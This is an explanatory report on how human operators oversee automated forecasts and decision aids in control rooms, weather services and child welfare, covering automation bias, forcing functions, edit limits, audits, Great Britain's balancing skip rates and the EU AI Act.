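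Forecasters may routinely edit automated forecasts despite the work involved. In *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (2018), the meteorologist Cliff Mass complains that US National Weather Service forecasters spend much of their time editing automated forecasts and generally don't improve them. If editing is the job, leaving a forecast alone can feel like neglecting it, so an office may edit by default even though its software accepts any forecast that nobody changes.

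### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

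With one display, participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. With a second, they waited 30 seconds for it, and with a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison displays showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. On the same questions, the share who found the right ingredient was 8% with the ordinary displays, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting.

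Forcing people to think did not make them more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient in 57% of cases, and in 56% with the ordinary displays. They did much better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they answered about 67% of those cases correctly with forcing and 72% without.

These rough figures suggest when forcing might be worthwhile. Forcing gained 19 points when the advice was bad and lost about 5 when it was good. If a forecast fails 1% of the time, a mistake on a bad forecast would have to be about 26 times as harmful as a mistake on a good one for forcing to do more good than harm. If it fails 20% of the time, as in the stormy days of the earlier checking example, the two mistakes need only be about equally harmful. Forcing therefore makes sense only on days when the forecast is more likely to fail.

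In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were not significantly different. These averages show a milder effect than the paper's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. There was a clearer pattern among individuals, as those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

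People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more on the whole task, which included choosing a substitute. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved by similar amounts on just finding the ingredient.

Forcing procedures have since failed in at least one setting closer to professional work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such procedures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The same paper cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

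That second finding may explain some of the failures. Making a dispatcher pause over a demand forecast achieves little if the readings needed to check it are six screens away. Putting yesterday's demand and the latest temperatures beside the forecast would probably help more than a 30-second wait.

### Edits within limits

The main argument for letting people make limited edits is that many otherwise reject good forecasts altogether. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose it.

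The size of the permitted edit hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model whose forecasts they couldn't change, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. Even people limited to 2 points moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. Participants apparently wanted some control over the forecasts, even if it was slight.

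A third experiment compared accuracy after people had tried one method and seen how well it did. In the second round, people who could change the model's forecasts by at most 10 points had an average error of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who edited freely and 24.5 for those who relied only on their own judgement. The model's unedited forecasts had an average error of 18.2, which was not significantly different from 17.9. The limit kept people's edits from making the forecasts much worse, but they improved accuracy little or not at all.

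Letting operators edit forecasts could even weaken human oversight. People who had been able to edit the model's forecasts in the first round thought more highly of the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them then chose to use it without any edits, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to edit. This helps if the model forecasts better than the operator. But if the model later fails in a storm, an operator used to making token edits may trust it more without being any better able to judge it.

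The participants also had no information beyond the model's inputs. In the earlier example of a large factory closing, the software forecasts 50,000 megawatts and actual demand is 48,000. If adjustments are limited to 1%, an operator who knows about the closure can only reduce the forecast to 49,500, which is still 1,500 megawatts too high. Control rooms that set limits therefore need a way for operators to exceed them, such as by getting a second person's agreement.

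### Overriding a wrong score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to observe such a procedure. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. For the highest-risk calls, the software displays a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. For some time after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the software miscalculated some inputs and showed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

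The tool changed the workers' decisions. Before it existed, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned the label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls. But they did not always follow the label. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried it, and only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The need for approval may have deterred some overrides, but it did not prevent them all.

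Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right, because more than half of the investigated families in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second. Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

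This is encouraging evidence about omission errors, and it comes from professionals making real decisions. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the recalculated score was itself only a prediction. The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the software had a fault, so the fault continued to affect other calls.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is unclear whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Bainbridge had the same doubt about the second generation of plant operators.

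### What weather forecasters' edits add

Weather services' archives also show whether forecasters improve automated forecasts by editing them. The answer depends heavily on what the forecasters started from.

Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center improved on ECMWF's main physics-based model by 5% to 15% when predicting an inch or more of rain for the next day, according to Novak, Bailey and colleagues in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. But even for three inches or more, they did no better than an automated combination of several models, adjusted for known biases, which was ready about an hour earlier. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected ensemble beat them. A statistical correction could therefore provide much of the improvement that forecasters made to the raw models.

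Large changes helped more than small ones, as they did for the demand planners. Forecasters' small changes to an older type of statistically corrected temperature forecast reduced its error by about 5%, while their rare changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) reduced it by about 15%. Novak and colleagues recommend starting from the best automated forecast available and changing it only when confidence is high.

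The US National Weather Service developed the National Blend of Models, which automatically combines and corrects forecasts from many models. Mass shows that the blend's temperature forecasts were at least as good as those edited by forecasters up to a week ahead, and that its forecasts of precipitation over 12-hour periods were better. He wants forecasters to stop routine editing and intervene only on the rare occasions when the blend fails.

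Two commenters on Mass's post raise good objections. One asks about the largest errors, since people who run control systems often care more about the worst error than the average one, and Mass compares only averages. The other, like Bainbridge, doubts that people out of practice would recognise a failure in time.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has the most useful evidence, because it scored forecasters' edits separately in extreme conditions. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bureau compared its edited forecasts with the automated ones. In the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season, forecasters were unknowingly making temperature forecasts worse. After they saw the scores, they mostly left the automated forecasts alone. In later seasons, short-range forecasts improved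 by the equivalent of more than one day's lead time, so a forecast two days ahead was at least as good as the old one for the next day. Gains of that size from better weather models have historically taken about a decade.

In the "Black Summer" of 2019–20, forecasters' edits clearly improved automated forecasts of extreme heat one to three days ahead, by about a day's lead time at the shorter range. The improvement showed in a score that covered only the hottest 3% of temperatures and penalised false alarms. The usual average score showed little difference between edited and automated temperature forecasts.

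This is evidence against the conclusion that oversight is weakest where it is most needed, at least for heatwaves that are easy to foresee. It also shows that a service could abolish its most useful edits if it judged them by how much they help on an average day.

Forecasters also did well when they knew about a fault in the software. In south-western Australia, wind gauges at non-standard heights had distorted the data used to adjust the automated forecasts, which predicted too little wind. Forecasters corrected for this and gained one to two days of lead time. They also had their own methods for improving wind forecasts for high mountain peaks. The bureau interviewed them and put similar methods into the software, so forecasters no longer had to make these edits by hand.

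Some edits came from a misunderstanding. The automated wind forecast gave a middle value for a particular moment, whereas forecasters wanted the strongest sustained wind during the hour, which they needed for warnings. Neither was wrong, and the bureau solved the problem by producing both forecasts. California's raised demand forecasts mix a prediction with a safety margin, and might also benefit from separating the two.

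### Severe storms, with four levels of automation

Forecasters have much less time to edit when a tornado may be minutes away. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, by Karstens, Correia and colleagues, describes trials between 2014 and 2017 in which 30 US forecasters used experimental software to forecast the chance of tornadoes and other hazards. They worked with both live weather and past storms replayed as if live. They could choose among four levels of automation, with the software supplying some or all of a forecast.

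Forecasters used the software's first guess more each year, and Karstens and colleagues link this to improvements in the software and its predictions. Greater use does not show that forecasters relied on it appropriately. In an earlier trial, the automated probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasters' and produced false alarms over a smaller area, but were worse on other measures.

The amount of work a tool required also affected whether forecasters used it. The severe-storm software outlined the threatened area and gave a probability. The early tornado tools did neither, so forecasters had to interpret them and made little use of them, according to *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025). In 2021, the trials added a tornado tool that supplied a location and probability.

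When forecasters start from an automated first guess, they disagree much less about the chance that a given storm will produce severe weather. Calhoun and colleagues present this as an improvement, but forecasters would also agree more if they were anchoring on the software's figure.

The forecasters kept the decision to warn separate from the probability. In trials from 2021 to 2024, they typically issued tornado warnings when the probability was 25–60% and severe thunderstorm warnings when it was 40–75%. The lower range for tornadoes follows the cost–loss rule, because missing a tornado does more harm. Developers are now testing the probabilities as the basis for a tool that would recommend warnings. Forecasters would then start from a proposed decision instead of a number, which would probably make it harder to apply their own threshold.

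### When to edit

An edit makes a single forecast more accurate only if the outcome falls beyond the halfway point between the old number and the new one. If a dispatcher raises a demand forecast from 50,000 to 51,000 megawatts, the edit helps only if demand turns out to be above 50,500.

A similar rule applies on average. If demand in some situation exceeds the forecast by an average of *m* and the operator adds *a*, the edit changes the mean squared error by *a*² − 2*am*, so it helps only if *a* is less than twice *m*. For example, if demand in cold snaps exceeds the forecast by 600 megawatts on average, the best addition is 600. Adding 1,000 still improves the forecast, but adding 1,500 makes it worse, even though the operator is right to raise it.

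A control room can estimate *m* by sorting past forecasts into situations and comparing them with what happened. It can then choose a procedure for each kind of edit, as in this invented example:

| Kind of edit | Past cases | Average effect on error | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small change with no new information | 400 | 30 MW worse | Leave out |
| The same shortfall every winter evening | 150 | 200 MW better | Edit by hand until the software includes it |
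| Known factory closure | 25 | 900 MW better | Encourage, with a one-line reason |
| Temperature beyond past records | 3 | 400 MW better | Allow, with a second opinion if there is time |

The edits worth encouraging improve the forecast enough to justify the operator's time, and they usually rely on information the software lacks. Three cases of record temperatures are too few to prove anything, but forbidding edits in those conditions could be disastrous if the forecast is badly wrong. The control room should therefore allow them, and should not average their results with those of the 400 small changes.

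Dietvorst's experiments allowed only small edits to a model's forecasts, whereas demand planners and weather forecasters did best with large edits, probably because they made those when they had specific information. A maximum edit size suits people who have no information beyond the model's, but a minimum may be better for operators who sometimes do, since it would prevent fiddling and still allow real corrections.

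### Time in an emergency

Any extra step takes time, and the delay matters most in an emergency. A 30-second wait for each of 20 recommended plants would take ten of the Texas operator's 47 minutes, which also have to cover the computer run. An air traffic controller with a two-minute conflict alert would lose a quarter of that time to one such wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

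An extra check is sometimes not worth the delay, and a simple calculation can identify those cases. Suppose a check takes one minute and has a 2% chance of preventing a $500,000 mistake, so it is worth $10,000 on average. The operator should make the check if a minute of delay costs $2,000, but the procedure should let the operator skip it if that minute costs $20,000.

Operators can make independent estimates and agree on warning thresholds before an emergency. When time is short, they can act first and record their reasons afterwards.

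The extra step can also apply to only one of the two choices. In Allegheny County, workers needed approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated, but not to investigate it. A flood office could let one person issue a warning immediately but require two people to cancel a warning that the software recommends. This makes false alarms more likely, so it best suits precautions that do little harm when they prove unnecessary.

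Software can also reduce the work of overriding a forecast. At The Weather Channel, forecasters mark an area on a map and set filters that alter the automated forecast as new data arrive, which Stuart and colleagues call "human over the loop". A forecaster tracking a fast-moving storm doesn't have to repeat the same edit every time the model updates. But a filter could remain in place after the reason for it has gone, so each one should expire unless someone renews it.

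## Accountability, audits of decisions and legal duties

Several override procedures require operators to explain their decisions, in the hope that people who must answer for a decision will check more carefully before making it. Experiments give this idea some support, but the effect seems to depend on what people have to answer for.

### Does accountability increase checking?

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias among students in a flight simulation. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who had nothing to justify. Holding students accountable for their response times or for how well they tracked a moving target did not have this effect. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues attribute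 the improvement to deeper processing of the information and more checking of the automated aid's advice.

The difference makes sense because checking a gauge takes time. A student judged on speed has a reason to accept the aid's answer without checking. A flood office that judged its staff mainly on how quickly they issued forecasts would give them the same reason.

Other results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance. The airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable did no better than other pilots, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for mistakes. In an Arizona State University thesis,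 Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

Kupfer and colleagues compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one.

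All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check the ratings. Another group read that EU data-protection law required them to check, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job |
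| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic only | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking, but the reminder had no significant effect on any of them. People who read the reminder did feel more responsible. Neither message improved the choices, but participants in every group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement.

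A general warning gives people a reason to check but doesn't tell them where to look, and some of the extra checking was also in the wrong place. For the second job, transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot were the only pages on which people who had read the warning spent significantly more time than the control group. The dashboard's errors were visible on other pages.

The people who had read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. Part of this difference was accurate rather than false confidence, because they had checked more, and two of the four questions behind the self-ratings asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked.

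Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability works when people answer for how they decide and not for the result. That doesn't fit the flight simulation well, because overall performance and accuracy are results. It doesn't fit their own experiment well either, since they told the responsible group to expect questions about its reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated, so a reminder adds little. Operators may expect the same at work.

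It would make sense for a control room to hold operators accountable for the accuracy of their decisions and to tell them which errors are common in a particular forecast. A notice that staff are responsible for their decisions would probably have very little effect.

### What an audit must record

To judge a decision, an auditor has to reconstruct what the operator knew at the time. This requires five pieces of information, shown here for a hypothetical evening at a grid company.

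| Item | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast as shown | 50,000 MW for 6 p.m., 90% confidence, displayed at 10:40 a.m. | Later runs replace the forecast |
| Evidence available | Temperature 4°C below the forecast's input; the operator opened the page at 10:42 | Accepting a wrong forecast was reasonable if nothing contradicted it |
| Decision | Accepted unchanged | Doing nothing is also a decision |
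| Reason | "Expect temperature to recover by noon" | A good reason can precede a bad result |
| Outcome | 51,900 MW | Shows whether the decision helped |

Except in an emergency, operators should record their reason for a decision before they know the outcome. Later accounts can be unreliable, as with the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that weren't there. Reviewers should also judge whether the evidence supported the decision before they learn the outcome, because it is easy to call a warning sign obvious after a blackout.

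The outcome of a rejected option can't be observed, as when a dispatcher refuses a proposed train order. The auditor then needs a simulation of that option and must treat the result as an estimate.

Automation bias shows up among the forecasts that operators accept, so an audit that covers only overrides will miss it. Such an audit can only find forecasts that operators should have left alone. Most control rooms would still review overrides by default, because there are fewer of them and each one leaves a record.

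Suppose operators accept 900 of 1,000 forecasts and override 100, and 55 of the overrides make the forecast worse. A manager who sees only these figures would tell staff to override less. But 60 of the 900 accepted forecasts were badly wrong. An auditor reviews all 60 and finds that strong contrary evidence was on the screen in 45 cases. The auditor also reviews a random 60 of the other 840 and finds two cases in which operators ignored equally strong evidence but the forecast happened to be right, which suggests about 28 such cases among the 840.

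Operators therefore accepted a forecast against strong evidence about 73 times. An audit of overrides would find none of these cases, and an audit of bad outcomes would find 45. The random sample shows that the evidence was worth acting on, since the forecast was wrong in 45 of the about 73 cases, or 62%. That figure is rough because it depends on just two cases in the sample, so a real audit would need a larger sample.

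Auditing only overrides also encourages operators to accept recommendations, because accepting is safer for their careers if they have to defend every override but never an acceptance. The Texas grid operator avoids this by requiring a reason whether its staff accept or reject a recommended plant.

### Skips in Great Britain

Great Britain has an unusually detailed public audit of control-room decisions. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps supply and demand equal by paying power stations, batteries and other units to change their output. The companies that run these units submit prices in a market called the Balancing Mechanism. An *offer* is a price for increasing output, and a *bid* is a price for reducing it or for taking power from the grid.

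NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as the control room instructing a unit when a cheaper alternative is available. The skip rate is the volume of energy skipped divided by the volume the control room would have used if it had always taken the cheapest available units.

Suppose the control room needs 100 megawatt-hours, and the cheapest offers are 60 from batteries and 40 from gas plants. If it takes 20 from batteries and 80 from gas, it skips 40 megawatt-hours of battery power. The overall skip rate is 40/100, or 40%, and the rate for batteries is 40/60, or 67%.

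Before calculating the rate, NESO excludes energy that the control room could not reasonably have used. Among other things, it removes:

- offers from wind farms;
- energy that was not available in time or was stuck behind a congested line;
- actions that solved a problem on the network, such as a voltage problem, instead of balancing supply and demand;
- energy that would have required reversing an earlier instruction;
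- units that need 31 minutes or more to start, or have to stay on or off for at least that long.

These exclusions are sensible, but the control room itself labels some of its actions as taken for network reasons. An engineer who applied this label too freely would remove skips from the count. An auditor should therefore sample the labels as well as the skips.

### Why a skip may not be an override or an error

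The calculation treats each five-minute period separately, but the cheapest choice for one period can cost more over an evening. For example, if the control room pays a battery behind a congested line not to export, the battery stays full and tries to export again in the next period. Suppose each payment costs £10 per megawatt-hour, while turning down a gas plant once costs £30 and lets the battery empty. If the battery tries to export six times, paying it each time costs £60. According to NESO, engineers sometimes pass over a battery for this reason, and the method records this as a skip.

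Engineers may also save a battery for the evening peak. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* confirms that these cases still count as skips. Such skips may be a precaution, like the California operators' adjustments to the demand forecast, and the right test is whether the spare energy was worth its cost.

Engineers receive dispatch advice from software, and they can skip the cheapest unit either by overriding that advice or by following advice that leaves the unit out. A low skip rate is also ambiguous, because it could reflect careful engineers or engineers who approve good advice without reading it. The published skip rates do not distinguish these cases.

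Skips also vary in importance, but passing over a unit that is £1 cheaper counts the same as passing over one that is £100 cheaper. NESO estimates that skips cost about £2.9 million a month, or about 1% of the £302 million it spent on balancing in July 2026. Assuming that each battery can charge and discharge only once a day reduces the estimate by about a quarter.

### The causes NESO tested

NESO and its consultants collected possible causes in workshops, then tested 25 of them against operating data. They compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models and finished the main analysis in April 2026. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* rates the effect of each cause, including these:

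| Effect on skips | Causes |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Holding units ready to steady the grid's frequency; contracts to keep units in reserve; dividing units into control-room zones |
| Moderate | Errors in wind forecasts; older and newer dispatch software; failed communication links; saving capacity for the peak |
| Weak | Individual engineers' decisions; difficult system conditions; errors in demand forecasts |

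The analysts could rate a cause "strong" if it changed the skip rate by more than 2% or affected more than 5% of the energy skipped or taken out of price order. They used their judgement where the measures disagreed. A strong cause may therefore explain only a small part of the total, and NESO calls the combined analysis of all the causes inconclusive.

The strong causes have little to do with engineers' trust in software. NESO groups units into zones such as north, south, wind and battery, partly to share out the work and partly because its dispatch software requires it. If an engineer chooses an expensive unit in one zone, a cheaper one in another may go unused. Frequency response is mostly a measurement problem, since a unit already doing another job can look as if the control room ignored it.

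The analysts also compared engineers anonymously. An engineer's total experience was only weakly related to skips. The relationship was moderate for people with fewer shifts in the data, but this may be due to chance, since small samples produce more extreme averages.

Difficult conditions had no measurable relationship with skips. This is weak evidence against the idea that oversight deteriorates in a crisis, because a skip is a poor sign of a mistake. When the skip rate rose to 39% in July 2026, NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) linked the increase to a more challenging balancing environment, in which engineers may have committed slower plants early and kept batteries in reserve. This explanation seems at odds with the earlier finding, but both could be true if the difficult conditions in the earlier data were of another kind.

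The finding on demand forecasts is similarly limited. In July 2026 the average error of the day-ahead demand forecast was 813 megawatts, 55% above the average for the previous five Julys, but the earlier analysis found no link between the forecast and that month's skips. A bad forecast can still cause an expensive decision that is not a skip. If the control room starts too many plants because it expects high demand, it can then use the cheapest of them in perfect price order.

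The biggest gap is in the evidence about the reasons for decisions. The Energy Networks Association describes a related NESO project that defines a decision as an instruction to a unit, builds models to predict those instructions, and then looks for the factors that most affect the predictions. The project team chose this indirect method because there were too many instructions in a shift to study each one. But a decision not to instruct a unit leaves no instruction to study, so omission errors are hard to see.

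NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, nearly five a minute, according to Dyke in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. Engineers can't explain all of them, but they could explain a random sample of 200 a month, including cases where they took the cheapest unit. Their explanations would reveal reasons that no model can recover from prices and volumes.

### Did the review reduce skips?

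Batteries' average skip rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, as ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) gives a battery rate of 35% for May. For all units together, the rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. In February 2026, Dyke's *Skip Rate Reduction Target* set a 30% target for the first half of the year, which the control room missed with a rate of 31%.

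Most of this fall can't be due to the analysis of causes, which NESO finished in April 2026, after the overall rate had come down. New rules that give the control room better data on how much energy batteries hold are also too recent to account for most of it. Their deadline was 5 November 2026, although some battery owners began sending the data earlier.

New software is a better candidate. The Open Balancing Platform, which NESO introduced in December 2023, lets an engineer instruct hundreds of batteries and small units with one command. By early 2025 the control room was using more than five times as much battery energy as in late 2023, but it still skipped about half of what it should have used, so sending instructions faster was evidently not enough by itself.

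Skip rates for other technologies also show that the platform is an incomplete explanation. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the skip rate fell from about 38% to 26% for large gas plants and from 37% to 17% for biomass, but for batteries it was about 44% in both months. NESO says the platform instructs only batteries and small units, so batteries should have improved most if it were the main cause.

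NESO made other changes that apply to more kinds of unit. It trained engineers to avoid skips, put more staff on balancing and gave the control room a monitor that shows skips soon after they happen. NESO credits the fall during 2025 to both the monitor and the platform, while Dyke attributes it to many improvements together. The monitor came out of the wider review, so the review probably did help by giving engineers feedback. The Australian weather forecasters who stopped making harmful edits after seeing their scores are an encouraging precedent. But NESO introduced these measures at overlapping times and had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

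The improvement may not last. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered more than twice as much energy in the summer of 2026 as a year earlier, but that NESO took almost the same amount in both summers. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* adds that NESO took only 5% of the battery offers that were in price order in August. That is far less than NESO's skip rate suggests, so the two organisations must be counting different things. NESO's exclusions probably account for much of the gap.

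Even NESO's own skip rate can improve while the skipped volume increases. In July 2026 the control room skipped 241 gigawatt-hours, up from 205 a year earlier. The rate still fell by 2.4 percentage points because the volume the control room should have used grew faster, from 493 to 615 gigawatt-hours.

The monitor has become another decision aid, because it now shows engineers which units to instruct to minimise skips. If managers watch the skip rate, engineers have a reason to follow the monitor even when it would be wiser to save a battery for the evening. As in the flight simulation, it matters what people are held accountable for, and total cost over the day would be a better measure than price order in each five-minute period.

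### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most for operators.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. This covers the forecast and perhaps the data behind it, but doesn't clearly cover the operator's reason for accepting or rejecting the output. The Act requires only certain biometric systems to log who verified a result.

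Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the design to help people stay aware of it. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, awareness led people to check more but not to choose better, which suggests that it is a weak protection.

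Article 26 covers the organisations that use the system. A grid company would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an audit of rare events, because a company that deleted its logs after six months could not compare this winter's storms with last winter's.

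The Act is less clear about which forecasting tools these duties cover. Its critical-infrastructure category covers AI systems intended as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital narrows this to systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

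A demand forecast used to choose which power stations run tomorrow probably falls outside the category, because its purpose is planning and a grid can't function without some forecast of demand. One could argue the opposite, since a bad enough forecast could contribute to a blackout and endanger people. Software that predicts an overload and disconnects a line to prevent it is much more likely to be covered. Even a listed system can stay out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a person's decision. A company could try to describe many forecasts that way, although the evidence on defaults and anchoring shows that preparatory work can strongly influence a decision.

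The category omits several of the services that rely most on forecasts, including railways and air traffic control. The Act leaves AI in trains and aviation equipment largely to separate transport law. The category covers water supply but not flood warnings, and a conventional weather model that solves physical equations probably isn't an AI system under the Act. Article 14 may therefore not protect a flood forecaster who relies too much on a model, even though the maker of a far less important tool for protecting a heating network has to comply with it.

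None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so an operator could use an older forecasting tool for years without the duties applying.

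### New York and the CISA guidance

King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, reported on 17 September 2026 that New York had decided to start by finding out how utilities use AI. More utilities were adopting it to inspect facilities, model power cuts and serve customers. A model of where a storm will cut off power counts as an automated forecast, because managers use it to decide where to send repair crews.

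Monitoring has an advantage over the EU's approach because a regulator can ask about a tool without first proving that it is a safety component. The value of monitoring depends on what the regulator asks, since a list of tools would show where AI is used but not whether staff catch its mistakes. For a model that predicts power cuts, the regulator would learn much more by asking how accurate it was in major storms, how often staff changed its output, and whether the changes helped.

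In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as substations and water pumps. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks particular to AI, decide whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and make sure people can oversee the system and fall back on safe operation if it fails. One of the risks they list is that operators lose manual skills.

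The guidance is voluntary and mainly about security. It is still more useful to a control room than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers whether the company should use AI for the task at all. Article 14 covers how people can supervise an AI system once the company has decided to use it.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person is formally responsible but relies too heavily on the machine. The legal scholar Ben Green argues this more fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies.

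Green argues that these policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when the evidence shows that they mostly can't. The policies also do harm, because a government agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person takes the blame for failures that the agency or the software's developer should have prevented. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public has a say in whether to adopt the algorithm.

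Much of the evidence from infrastructure supports this. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio already had the authority to act, but they didn't know that their alarm software had stopped. Making them legally responsible for overseeing the software would not have changed that.

The best reply is that Green's premise is too general. People oversee some systems well, particularly when they have information that the software lacks and soon find out whether they were right. Examples include Australian forecasters of extreme heat, US forecasters of rapidly strengthening hurricanes, and the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who caught scores that were too low. A grid company learns within a day how much power people used, while a court that uses an algorithm to predict reoffending may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and may never learn this for the people it keeps in prison.

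This reply works for ordinary forecasts and for severe weather that people can see coming. It is much weaker for sudden, rare failures, because operators get almost no feedback on those. It also doesn't refute Green's proposal, which is to demand evidence, not to remove the person. The practical disagreement is therefore narrow. Laws can reasonably require human oversight, but a company shouldn't rely on it until somebody has measured how well it works.

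Suppose a forecast fails 1% of the time, and the company's safety case assumes that operators catch nine failures out of ten. The expected rate of uncaught failures is then 0.1%. In a simulator, however, the operators catch only 10 of 40 planted failures. If they do the same at work, the real rate is 0.75%, more than seven times what the company assumed. With only 40 trials, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, but even the top of that range is far below the assumed 90%.

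Article 26 requires competence and training but does not require companies to test their operators' detection rate, so a company could comply without knowing it. Simulator tests will tend to overstate this rate, because people in a test expect something to go wrong. A company that gets a poor result can improve the display, add an independent alarm or hold more reserve, and then test again before it relies on the operator.
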